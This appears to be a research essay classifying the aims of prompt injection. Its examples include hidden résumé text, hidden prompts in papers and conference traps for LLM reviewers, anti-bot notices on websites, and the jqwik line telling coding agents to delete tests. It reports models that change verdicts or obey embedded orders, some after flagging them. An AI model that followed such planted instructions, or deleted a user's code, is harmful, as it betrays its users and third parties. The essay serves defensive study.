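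A category that covers every attack doesn't help a defender decide where to look. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise an unpaid invoice for $500. One injection makes the agent pay the invoice, and another makes it report the total as $50. Both are losses of integrity. A defence that limits which actions the agent may take can block the payment, which the user never requested, but it can't catch the false total, because the user did ask for a summary. A tester who tried only the payment and then marked "integrity" as covered would miss the second attack.

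### PIAtlas and the six ways to build an injection

PIAtlas, the classification that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, supports a better argument against novelty. It separates an attack's goal, delivery and construction. The goal is the kind of thing the attacker requests in the text, which corresponds to the aim. Delivery is how the text arrives, which is roughly the route, although it also includes things like whether the text is hidden from human readers. Construction is everything else about how the attacker builds the text, and it is the only one of the three that PIAtlas classifies.

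Damianakis and Psounis describe the model as making six decisions about a piece of text. It reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises it as an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation, and chooses the form of its response. An attacker can interfere with any of these decisions without changing the request. In their running example, the request is for an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. An attacker can make that request while imitating a trusted source, disguising the wording or claiming authority, for example. Damianakis and Psounis define one class of construction for each decision and divide the six classes into 34 techniques.

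A comparison of PIAtlas with the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes found none that required a seventh class. PIAtlas treats tool poisoning, memory poisoning (planting instructions in what an agent remembers between sessions) and injection between agents as new channels for familiar constructions. A sceptic could conclude that the developments since 2023 are old attacks in new places.

The comparison is good evidence that attackers still construct their text in the same ways, but it can't show that their aims are unchanged, because Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else could change. A new request would therefore not show up as a new class. Of the 1,488 earlier categories, 709 had no counterpart among the six classes because they concerned other matters, such as goals and delivery. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this limit. After mapping thirteen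 publicly disclosed incidents, they wrote that in many of them delivery was the trick that mattered.

Their phrase "new channels" nevertheless rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim a new aim. A poisoned tool server and a message from another agent are both new routes under the definitions above. Anyone who thinks either has brought a new aim should be able to name an outcome that attackers were not already seeking by other means.

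In their 2023 classification, Greshake and colleagues thought it conceivable that every known cyber threat would carry over to LLM applications. A sceptic can also argue from this that they foresaw, in a general way, whatever came later. But a tester can't turn that remark into a test, and it covers only known cyber threats, which don't obviously include a job applicant's attempt to get a good reference from an LLM.

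### Judging a 2023 list in 2026

People still use lists like the one by Greshake and colleagues, so a gap can mislead a tester today. Calling an aim missing is not a criticism of that early work, since it could hardly have described products that nobody had built.

Hindsight could still distort the judgement about what is missing, though other documents from 2023 reduce that risk somewhat. OWASP gave doctored résumés and unauthorised purchases as examples that year, so a reader can see that the six categories lack them without knowing about later events. Hindsight is a greater concern with website owners who plant instructions against automated readers, and with agents that deceive one another during a shared task, because the early lists offer less help with those cases.

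Hindsight can also make an old list look better than it was, because after an incident a reader can usually find some sentence in an earlier paper that seems to predict it. The 2023 list deserves credit for anticipating the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot because it specifically described an email assistant leaking private data. A general warning about autonomous systems would not deserve the same credit. Requiring the tester to point to particular words guards against giving a list too much or too little credit, but not against bias in the choice of cases. The five developments were chosen because they later attracted attention, so they can't show what share of all attacks the list would have missed.

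### Who has a right to the outcome

Some injectors have legitimate aims. A job applicant, for example, wants the employer's agent to think well of them and may write their résumé accordingly. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had to decide when such influence becomes an attack. Their tool, MetaPI, converts existing tests of agent performance into tests of prompt injection. For each task, it has to choose a place to plant text and an objective that someone writing there might plausibly pursue.

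MetaPI starts from a run in which the agent completes the task normally. It identifies the required actions that change something, such as submitting a payment, and traces which information the agent needed for them. A single search can return text from several people, so the tool divides the results by owner. If the agent searches an inbox for a bill, the biller is a participant, and the senders of unrelated emails in the results are bystanders.

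A bystander has no legitimate role in the task, so MetaPI allows a bystander any malicious objective. Under what Wang and colleagues call the owner-authority rule, a participant's text is an attack only if it seeks an outcome the participant has no right to claim or decide.

Under this rule, a résumé that presents the candidate as an expert in AI security is not an injection, because candidates may describe their own qualifications. Hidden keywords that only named the candidate's skills would not be an injection either. A résumé that contains an instruction for the recruiter's agent to hire the candidate is an injection, because the decision belongs to the employer. A statement that the human resources department has already approved the hire is also an injection, because a candidate can neither grant that approval nor speak for the department.

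The invoice example shows why the outcome alone can't determine whether something is an injection. A biller who changes the amount on their own invoice has the authority to do so, and Wang and colleagues call this ordinary data manipulation. If an unrelated email makes the agent pay that same changed amount, it is an injection, because the sender has no authority over the bill. A biller who overcharges may be committing fraud, but the same false invoice could also fool a human clerk.

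The working instructions for MetaPI reduce the rule to whether the injector could have got the same result through ordinary edits to content they are entitled to edit. A changed price is not an injection, because merchants set the prices of their own goods. A product listing that gets the agent to send the customer's password is an injection, because a merchant can't obtain the password through ordinary edits to a listing.

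MetaPI separately distinguishes two kinds of objective. Action deflection changes something the agent would have done anyway, such as the recipient or amount of a payment. Action injection adds a new action, such as sending out a password, and may leave the original task intact. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) had already made much the same distinction between an action the user did not request and a change to one the user did. The distinction describes how the outcome relates to the task, so it doesn't by itself mark a new aim. For example, an attacker who wants money can divert a planned payment or add an extra one.

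Wang and colleagues generated 183 attacks, of which 104 were deflections and 79 added an action. The deflections succeeded more often in tests on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday consumer apps. Whether the injector was a participant or a bystander made little consistent difference to success. The injector's position therefore seems to matter much more to whether something counts as an attack than to whether it works. However, the comparison covers one set of tasks and one model, and participants were limited to objectives beyond their authority.

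### Where the rule is hard to apply

Authority can depend on facts that the agent can't check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) discusses an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should take it into account, and a defence that ignores all such claims will block legitimate refunds. The same could happen with a résumé that mentions an approval the candidate really has. An agent can use the owner-authority rule to determine who may make a decision, but not whether that person has already made it.

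Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether a false claim of authority can be detected from the text alone. They wrote pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed a permission the user had not given. Two widely available injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors look for the typical wording of an injection, and these emails had none. A reader would need to know what the user had authorised to be able to judge them.

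The user's request can also change what a participant may do. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

MetaPI uses an LLM to judge authority and keeps the attack when the LLM can't reach a verdict, so some of the 183 may be cases that a person would call ordinary influence. The rule also doesn't cover what the injector hopes to gain. A tester can use it to conclude that website owners may decide what their own pages say, but it is less useful when an owner wants a visiting agent to stop reading and leave.

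## Site owners and organisers who plant instructions against automated readers

In defensive injection, a site owner or organiser plants instructions to deter, detect or disrupt automated readers. A publisher may do this because it doesn't want anyone to train a model on its articles, and an employer may do it to find out which applications a machine wrote. The best evidence of how common defensive injection is comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), who carried out the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite.

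### Counting instructions on the web

Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 edition, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, collected from earlier research and expanded with synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, so they can find servers that no other page links to.

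The search returned 31,206 matches. About half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and checking them, two reviewers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They accepted all 7,887 matches in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display, without checking each one. The researchers reasoned that such wording was unlikely to appear there by accident. That is plausible, but just over half of the 15,387 injections were counted on that assumption.

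The total number of hosts doesn't show how common the practice is. Only 285 of them came from Common Crawl, or about one in 87,000 of the hosts in the scan. Most of the others came from Censys, where the researchers retrieved only machines that matched their phrases. In addition, 1,018 hosts carry the same template, an order to repeat a fixed string forever, and 1,017 use the same unusual header field. Because these two numbers are so close, about half of the hosts may run the same software or belong to a few operators.

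The sites' own operators, rather than intruders, had written 78.4 per cent of the injections. Another 20.1 per cent were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.4 per cent were in comments and other user contributions. The researchers also looked up copies of the Common Crawl pages archived a year earlier, and 65.8 per cent of those they could retrieve already contained an injection.

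A keyword search misses instructions that are subtle, in another language or inside an image, and Khodayari and colleagues present their total as a lower bound. They found that 99 per cent of the injections try to replace the model's task outright, which is largely what a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would be expected to find. The search could easily have missed a polite notice asking AI companies not to reuse a page, so the study may undercount the mildest form of defence.

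### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues used software to group injections with similar meanings. Two researchers then independently read each group and named the aims they saw, revising the names as they went. One injection could have several labels. Because the researchers did not start from an existing list, aims that Greshake and colleagues had not thought of could appear, which makes the results a fair test of the 2023 list.

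The table gives the counts. Its last column shows the result of the checklist test, which is the 2023 threat, if any, that would have led a tester to look for each aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | 2023 threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Availability |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | None |
| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | None |
| Purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Impossible to say |
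| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Manipulated content, in part |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 10 | Information gathering |

The rows overlap a great deal. They add up to 20,249 labels on 15,387 injections, and the host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts carry both disruption and data protection labels. The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but on many sites the two seem to be parts of one effort. One notice in the collection tells the model to return random numbers, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The random numbers are meant to keep the text out of a training set. Some of the injections counted as offensive are therefore probably defensive, although nobody can say how many without asking the site owners.

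Almost all of the disruptive injections, 8,469 of them, are demands for rubbish such as random numbers or endless repetition. A tester working from the 2023 entry on availability would look for these. The entry fits less well with 157 injections that contain commands, for instance to delete files or database tables, because Greshake and colleagues were concerned with whether the model would keep working rather than with damage to the user's files.

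Data protection injections don't properly fit any threat on the list. About half concern personal information and are spread over 1,501 hosts. The other half concern copyright and appear on only 357 hosts, which the researchers take as a sign of larger content providers. The site owner succeeds if the operator of an AI system doesn't reuse the text. The closest threat on the list is perhaps manipulated content, which includes hiding a source from the user. A tester might therefore check whether a stranger could make a chatbot suppress a newspaper, but would have no particular reason to check whether the newspaper could make the chatbot leave out its own articles.

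Another practical weakness of these notices is that they can work only if an LLM reads them at some stage. A simple program that copies pages for later training contains no LLM to follow them.

In most cases of bot identification (2,499), the text tells any AI to include a certain word or phrase in what it writes. Site owners use this on sign-up forms, in forums and in support chats. The other 598, on just 18 hosts, are honeypots, traps that tell an agent to contact a particular address and so reveal itself. Information gathering, the threat that may sound closest, covers theft of the user's data. A person's use of an AI assistant could arguably count as private information too, but that would stretch the 2023 wording.

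The early taxonomies missed defensive injection, but researchers were already writing about it in 2023. Khodayari and colleagues cite a paper from that year by Chaofan Wang and others, *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys from ChatGPT with Prompt Injection*, on using injection to keep chatbots from answering surveys meant for people.

Data exfiltration, the aim OpenAI sees most often in attacks developed against ChatGPT, accounts for 13 injections. Nine target the developer's instructions and four target secrets such as access keys. This means that few people attempt data theft by leaving text on a public page, not that data theft is rare.

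### Google's measurement

In a similar sweep, Google staff searched Common Crawl for known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They describe harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of the site's own business, attempts to deter AI agents, and two kinds they call malicious: data theft and destruction.

The 32 per cent rise that Damianakis and Psounis cite is Google's figure for the malicious group alone. Google puts defensive injection in a separate group, which the figure does not cover. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands. Google's staff thought most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors, and they saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

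The two measurements use different boundaries between defence and offence. One site in Google's sweep sends AI readers to a page of text that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources. Google classifies this as deterrence, but Khodayari and colleagues would probably have classified it as disruption, which they count as offensive.

Google also found authors who only wanted AI summaries to add relevant context for readers, and pranksters who told AI assistants to change their tone of voice. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues heard that people were putting instructions for chatbots on their own pages. Those people may have had similar purposes, so they were not necessarily all defending something.

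Both measurements depend on Common Crawl, so they don't independently confirm each other. According to Google, the archive skips sites that require a login or tell crawlers to stay away. It therefore probably misses the sites of owners who object most strongly to automated readers.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions work. They chose 100 injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the code that describes a page), the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

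The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials on plain text, and the smallest models did so in 8 per cent. The rate fell to 1.1 per cent for HTML and for snapshots, and to 0.2 per cent for raw responses. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that about 87 per cent of the injections in their collection are invisible to human visitors. A page's code shows that a passage is hidden, which is a sign that it may be untrustworthy, but conversion to plain text makes the passage look like any other sentence.

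Part of the drop occurred because HTML and raw responses are long. In 20.3 per cent of the HTML trials and 25.8 per cent of the raw-response trials, the input was too big for the model to produce a usable answer, so these failures don't show resistance to injection. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, because only 3.5 per cent of those trials ended in an error. Recognising an injection didn't guarantee safety either, since in six trials a model pointed out the instruction and obeyed it anyway.

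These rates apply to summaries by a model working alone, and an agent with tools might do better or worse. The result is still discouraging for site owners, because an instruction that at least nine models in ten ignore will not keep many scrapers away.

### Traps for applicants and reviewers

Other defensive injections are meant to catch the person using the agent. One job posting in the collection tells AI assistants to begin the application by admitting that a bot wrote it, and asks human readers to ignore this instruction. An applicant who lets an agent write the letter and doesn't check it will submit that admission.

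Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers now hand the work to a chatbot. Conferences have developed hidden instructions into a systematic way to detect this. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers can hide an instruction in a paper's PDF that makes a chatbot put a chosen phrase in its review. An invented citation worked best and appeared in 98.6 per cent of the LLM-written reviews. When another LLM paraphrased the reviews, over 94 per cent of them kept the planted phrase.

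Detectors that look for an AI-like style will repeatedly accuse honest reviewers who happen to write that way. Rao and colleagues limit this risk by having the organisers pick each phrase at random. If the organisers choose the opening words of a review from N equally likely possibilities, an honest reviewer has at most a 1/N chance of beginning with exactly those words, whatever their style. Across n honest reviews, the chance of even one false accusation is at most n/N.

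This simple limit soon becomes too strict. One of Rao and colleagues' schemes has 1,200 possible openings, so organisers could check only 60 reviews if they wanted to keep the overall risk of a false accusation below 5 per cent. Rao and colleagues therefore developed a statistical test that controls the same risk across far more reviews. It produced no false accusations in more than ten thousand reviews in their experiments.

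The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a version of this method in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion.

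They found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. A person checked each case. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers under submission, and the conference rejected all 497 of those papers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review because of an accidental match at 0.0001. This doesn't show how much of a review the LLM wrote, and the chairs claim only that the reviewer used one at some point.

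In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. That is far above the rates for web pages, probably because the instruction was easier to combine with the model's task. A model can add an odd phrase to a review and still write the review, but it has to abandon its task to produce random numbers. The two experiments used different models and documents, so this explanation is not certain. If it is right, hidden instructions are much more useful to owners who want to detect AI readers than to those who want to drive them away.

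### Whether this is an attack

By the usual technical definition, a conference trap is an injection, because the reviewer's chatbot follows an instruction from someone other than the reviewer. Rao and colleagues themselves call the method indirect prompt injection. ICML nevertheless judges hidden prompts by their aim. Its 2025 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), calls it misconduct to hide a prompt that seeks a favourable review but accepts hidden prompts that detect LLM reviewers. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) goes a little further and suggests that a covert mark may be the most ethical defence against LLM reviews.

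The owner-authority rule leads to much the same answer. Organisers may decide how people review papers for their conference, and the Policy A reviewers had accepted the ban. Policy B is a more awkward case because the organisers marked every submitted paper, so reviewers who were allowed some help from an LLM also received the hidden instructions. ICML took no action against these reviewers, but its instructions may still have added strange phrases to reviews written with permitted help.

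The sharpest objections came when NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid similar prompts in papers later in 2026. The conference bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because doing so breaches confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who argues that a trap based on presumed bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thinks the trap puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

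Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort and co-authored the method, told The Transmitter that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review. He is not neutral, and neither his impression nor the objections of a few critics on social media are good evidence of general opinion. ICML's chairs also appeal to trust, which they think suffers when reviewers break a promise without consequences. Their case is stronger than it would be for a secret trap, because the reviewers had made an explicit promise and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

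NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. Auer, who sometimes converts papers to Word files, found a hidden prompt in the first paper he reviewed. Not knowing that the conference had planted it, he blamed the authors and rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after he found another prompt in a second paper and read about the practice on Reddit. The conference says it tells reviewers who report a prompt not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't report it could still reject a paper whose authors had used no AI and broken no rule.

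On the open web, site owners and the operators of automated readers have no agreed rules for access. Owners can use a robots.txt file to list what automated visitors may fetch, but Khodayari and colleagues cite research in which LLM-based agents did not consistently respect it. They decline to blame either side and suggest that the web needs enforceable, machine-readable access rules. Until those exist, writing a notice to AI models is one of the few options an owner has.

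Under the owner-authority rule, a notice telling an agent to leave is not an attack, since the owner could get the same result by taking the page down. An order to output only random numbers can exceed the owner's authority. Owners may put nonsense on their own pages, but if an agent is comparing ten sources for its user and obeys the order on one page, the user also loses what the other nine contained. The page's owner had no say over those sources, so in that case the defence is an attack on a third party's work.

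### The library that told agents to delete code

The clearest case of harm to a bystander's interests involves jqwik, a tool for testing Java software. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer released a version that prints a line telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *protestware for coding agents* that the program then erases the line from the screen, but the line remains in the recorded output that an agent reads when a user asks it to fix a bug. The user guide presents the erasure as a courtesy to human readers.

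The maintainer, Link, considers generative AI unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance". That is partly fair, since the source code was public and the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. But few programmers study the notes for a small update to a testing tool, and a user did not discover the line until two days after the release. Nesbitt adds that ordinary security scanners would not catch it, because they look for suspicious behaviour and this program only prints a sentence.

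The agent's user would bear the loss. According to *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection into their code* (2026), a developer named Batllet objected to who would be harmed rather than to the defensive intent, since an agent has no interests of its own and the destroyed work would belong to a person. Anthropic's Claude flagged the line and did not obey it. A weaker agent might have obeyed it, though neither account reports that anyone lost code.

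Link has the right to decide how jqwik works and to oppose its use by AI agents. But the tests that other people wrote with it belong to them, so the line is an attack under the owner-authority rule, whatever the motive. In the 2023 list, availability concerns the model's service, and no entry covers the deliberate destruction of a user's files. OWASP came closer that year with its example of an injection that deletes a user's emails.

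After the complaints, Link added the exact wording to the release notes but left the line in the program. The user who had reported it removed jqwik from their project.

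## Authors who want a favourable judgement: job applicants, researchers and sellers

In May 2023 Kai Greshake, the first author of that year's classification, hid tiny white text in a CV and asked the chatbot in Bing's sidebar whether to hire the candidate. The answer was yes. Greshake also got Quillbot, a summarising tool, to write about puppies. Hackaday's *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* (2023) presented the trick as a way for applicants to fight back against software that rejects them before a person reads their CV. No employer took part, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the trick would work in real hiring, but it made the idea public within months of the classification.

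An author uses a self-interested injection to make a system judge or rank the author's own content favourably. The nearest threat on the 2023 list is manipulated content, where a chatbot gives its user a false summary or leaves out a source. Both produce a slanted answer, but a job applicant is a participant in the task. A recruiter's agent has to read the résumé, so the usual advice to keep agents away from untrusted text doesn't help. The losses also fall on different people. The employer may interview the wrong person, and an honest applicant who never used the system may miss an interview.

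The slanted answer may still be true. An applicant who hides an instruction to recommend them in their résumé could be the best candidate anyway, so a tester can't find the attack by checking the agent's answer against the facts. The tester has to run the agent on the same résumé with and without the hidden text and compare the results.

### Two hundred thousand résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) was the first large count of hidden text in real applications. It used 196,682 anonymised résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform that collaborated on the study and now uses both of the study's detectors. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019,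 more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

The first detector looks for text that is hard to see, such as tiny type or letters the same colour as the page, and an LLM then decides whether someone hid it on purpose. The second gives a model images of the pages and the text that software extracts from the file, and asks what appears only in the extracted text. The researchers used the first detector for their full count because it costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the second costs more than a cent. The first detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19 per cent of the recent set and 0.91 per cent of the older one.

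Zhang and colleagues' claim that this is a conservative lower bound is doubtful, because the first detector's false alarms appear to outnumber its known misses. Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the first flagged 793. Hand checks of a sample suggest that about 683 of these contained hidden manipulation, which leaves about 110 false alarms. The second detector found 41 manipulated résumés that the first had missed.

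The detectors may have missed many cases. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But if 1 per cent of those résumés had contained it, a sample of 100 would still have included none of them more than a third of the time, and the true total would have been nearly twice as high. "About 1 per cent" is a fair estimate, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

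In the older set, the share of applicants who hid text was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent by the second half of 2025. The recent set shows a similar decline, from around 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, said that the trend was accelerating quickly. The estimated number of such résumés in the matching product did keep growing, because more people applied, but the share of applicants who hid text fell.

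### Injection or keyword stuffing

Applicants were hiding text in résumés long before employers had LLMs. The Independent describes candidates who scattered invisible phrases such as "leadership skills" through their résumés to get past crude keyword searches. *What is prompt injection?*, from the security firm Kaspersky's Securelist, mentions anecdotes about applicants who added the name of a prestigious school in an invisible font.

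Most of what Zhang and colleagues found looks like this older trick. In 90.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the recent set, and 95.7 per cent in the older one, the hidden text contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills, extra qualifications, invented experience, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. The rest contained orders such as "Hire Me" or false notices that the candidate had already moved to the next step. By the study's percentages, roughly 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained such orders or notices.

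The rate of prompt injection is one in 100 or one in 1,400, depending on the definition. Zhang and colleagues count any text relevant to hiring that an applicant hid on purpose. Under the owner-authority rule, what counts depends on whether the applicant has a right to the outcome, regardless of whether the text was hidden. The table compares the two definitions.

| Hidden text | Zhang and colleagues | Owner-authority rule |
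|---|---|---|
| Skills the applicant has | Injection | Not an injection, since applicants may describe themselves |
| Invented work history | Injection | Probably not an injection, though it may be fraud |
| Notice that the applicant has passed a stage | Injection | Injection, since only the employer can decide this |
| Order to recommend the applicant | Injection | Injection, for the same reason |

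The answer for invented work history follows the example of the biller who overcharges on their own invoice.

There is a good argument that the hiding should count. A visible list of forty skills might help the applicant with the software but would put off a recruiter, whereas a hidden list helps with the software without putting off the recruiter. Under the working instructions for MetaPI, the test is whether an ordinary edit could have achieved the same result, and here it couldn't quite have done so. On that reading, even a truthful hidden list might break the rule.

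Still, keyword stuffing seems the better name, because a model that counts hidden skills is following the employer's instructions, but on a different document from the one the recruiter sees. The study is therefore strong evidence that applicants try to manipulate automated screening, but it shows that very few of them do so by giving orders to an LLM. Such orders appeared in 9.5 per cent of flagged résumés in the recent set and 4.3 per cent in the older one, so the practice may be growing, although the two sets come from different sources, which could explain some of the gap.

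An employer doesn't have to settle the question to stop both tricks, because comparing the visible page with the extracted text will reveal either one. Tools that look for the wording of an injection do much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of these and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged so many honest applicants that fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

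Nobody knows whether the hidden text helped any of these applicants. The researchers had no hiring decisions for the résumés, and they chose not to test the text on a live screening system, to avoid harming applicants. They think skills listed in hidden text may work better than instructions. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as education and experience before scoring it, and a bare "Hire Me" may be lost at that stage.

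### Notes to the reviewer

Researchers who hid text in their papers mostly wrote instructions. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv. Most were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the journal Nature independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature tentatively traced the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which Nvidia researcher Jonathan Lorraine suggested hiding guidance for LLM-powered reviewers.

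Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 hidden prompts and sorted them by wording. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The remaining three listed strengths for the model to praise and trivial weaknesses it could mention. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, so Lin thinks authors were probably copying them from one another.

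Lin found no hidden prompts on four other preprint servers, which serve fields such as medicine and psychology. A search of published papers also found none. But an author could add a prompt to the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so these counts may include only authors who carelessly left the prompt in.

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers called its prompt inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from ICML. A Waseda professor, also a co-author, defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Timothée Poisot, a University of Montreal biologist who wrote none of the papers, thought the idea was brilliant, according to Smithsonian magazine. He had received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of an improved version, and he objected that an algorithm's bad review could damage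 a scientist's career.

One defence is that the prompt is a trap for reviewers who use LLMs. Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the author; it might, for example, make the model review a completely different paper. These prompts all favoured their authors. They would also work poorly as traps, because a glowing review by a chatbot looks much like one by a person. Agarwal and colleagues describe phrases that ICML planted in 2026, which could identify an LLM because an honest reviewer was unlikely to write them.

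A reviewer's misconduct doesn't entitle an author to choose the verdict. This holds even if the author only wants protection from an unfair judge, which is the better defence suggested by Poisot's complaint. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares the hidden prompt to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer shouldn't take it. The hidden prompt is also wrong under the owner-authority rule, because the decision to accept a paper belongs to the conference. Lin prefers the milder label "questionable research practice", because it describes the conduct without assuming bad intent.

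The penalties were light at first. ICML learned of the hidden prompts after it had chosen the papers for its 2025 meeting, and found them in a handful of accepted papers. It reported the authors to its oversight committee and board but did not remove the papers, because the meeting was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel. Rules have since become stricter, and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, classed hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct for 2026.

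### Whether the prompts change the verdict

The prompts that researchers actually used may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of them and found that the model ignored the request not to highlight any negatives. The request for a positive review had no clear effect, because the model rated the paper very highly without it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found similarly favourable ratings across a thousand machine-written reviews of ICLR papers. Simple injections pushed acceptance as high as 100 per cent, but many models already accepted more than 95 per cent of papers. This evidence suggests that an LLM reviewer is fairly unlikely to judge a paper harshly even without an injection.

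Lin cites a success rate of 98.6 per cent as evidence that hidden instructions can be highly effective. The figure appears to come from Rao and colleagues' work on traps, where it measured how often a chatbot inserted an invented citation, a much easier task than changing a verdict. In Lin's own test, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that an injection can reverse a verdict. The study used four versions of one urology paper: a control, and three with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Three models reviewed each version with and without a hidden sentence that called the article excellent and recommended accepting it. The researchers repeated every condition 30 times.

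The models never recommended acceptance without the hidden sentence, but almost always did with it. On a five-point scale, the average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. The share of reviews that found all the planted flaws in the methods section fell from 56.3 per cent to 25.6 per cent.

Choi and colleagues then asked the models to be strict. Two of them still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but the researchers did not count this as real resistance because the model recommended only minor revisions for every version and gave higher scores than it had without the hidden sentence.

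The results are striking, but the experiment was narrow. All four versions came from the same paper, so the 30 repetitions show only how consistently a model treats that paper. The models were also small and cheap, even by the standards of the time. The starting rate of zero may partly reflect the available options, since a model that liked the paper could still recommend a revision.

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested a wider range of papers, using 180 manuscripts on critical care and cardiology, half of them already published in leading journals. Four models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, recommended accepting or rejecting each manuscript. The researchers then hid a sentence in the manuscript asking for the opposite recommendation and ran the models again. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720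 cases (84.4 per cent). When the user told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, it still changed in 76.8 per cent of cases. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning does not meaningfully help.

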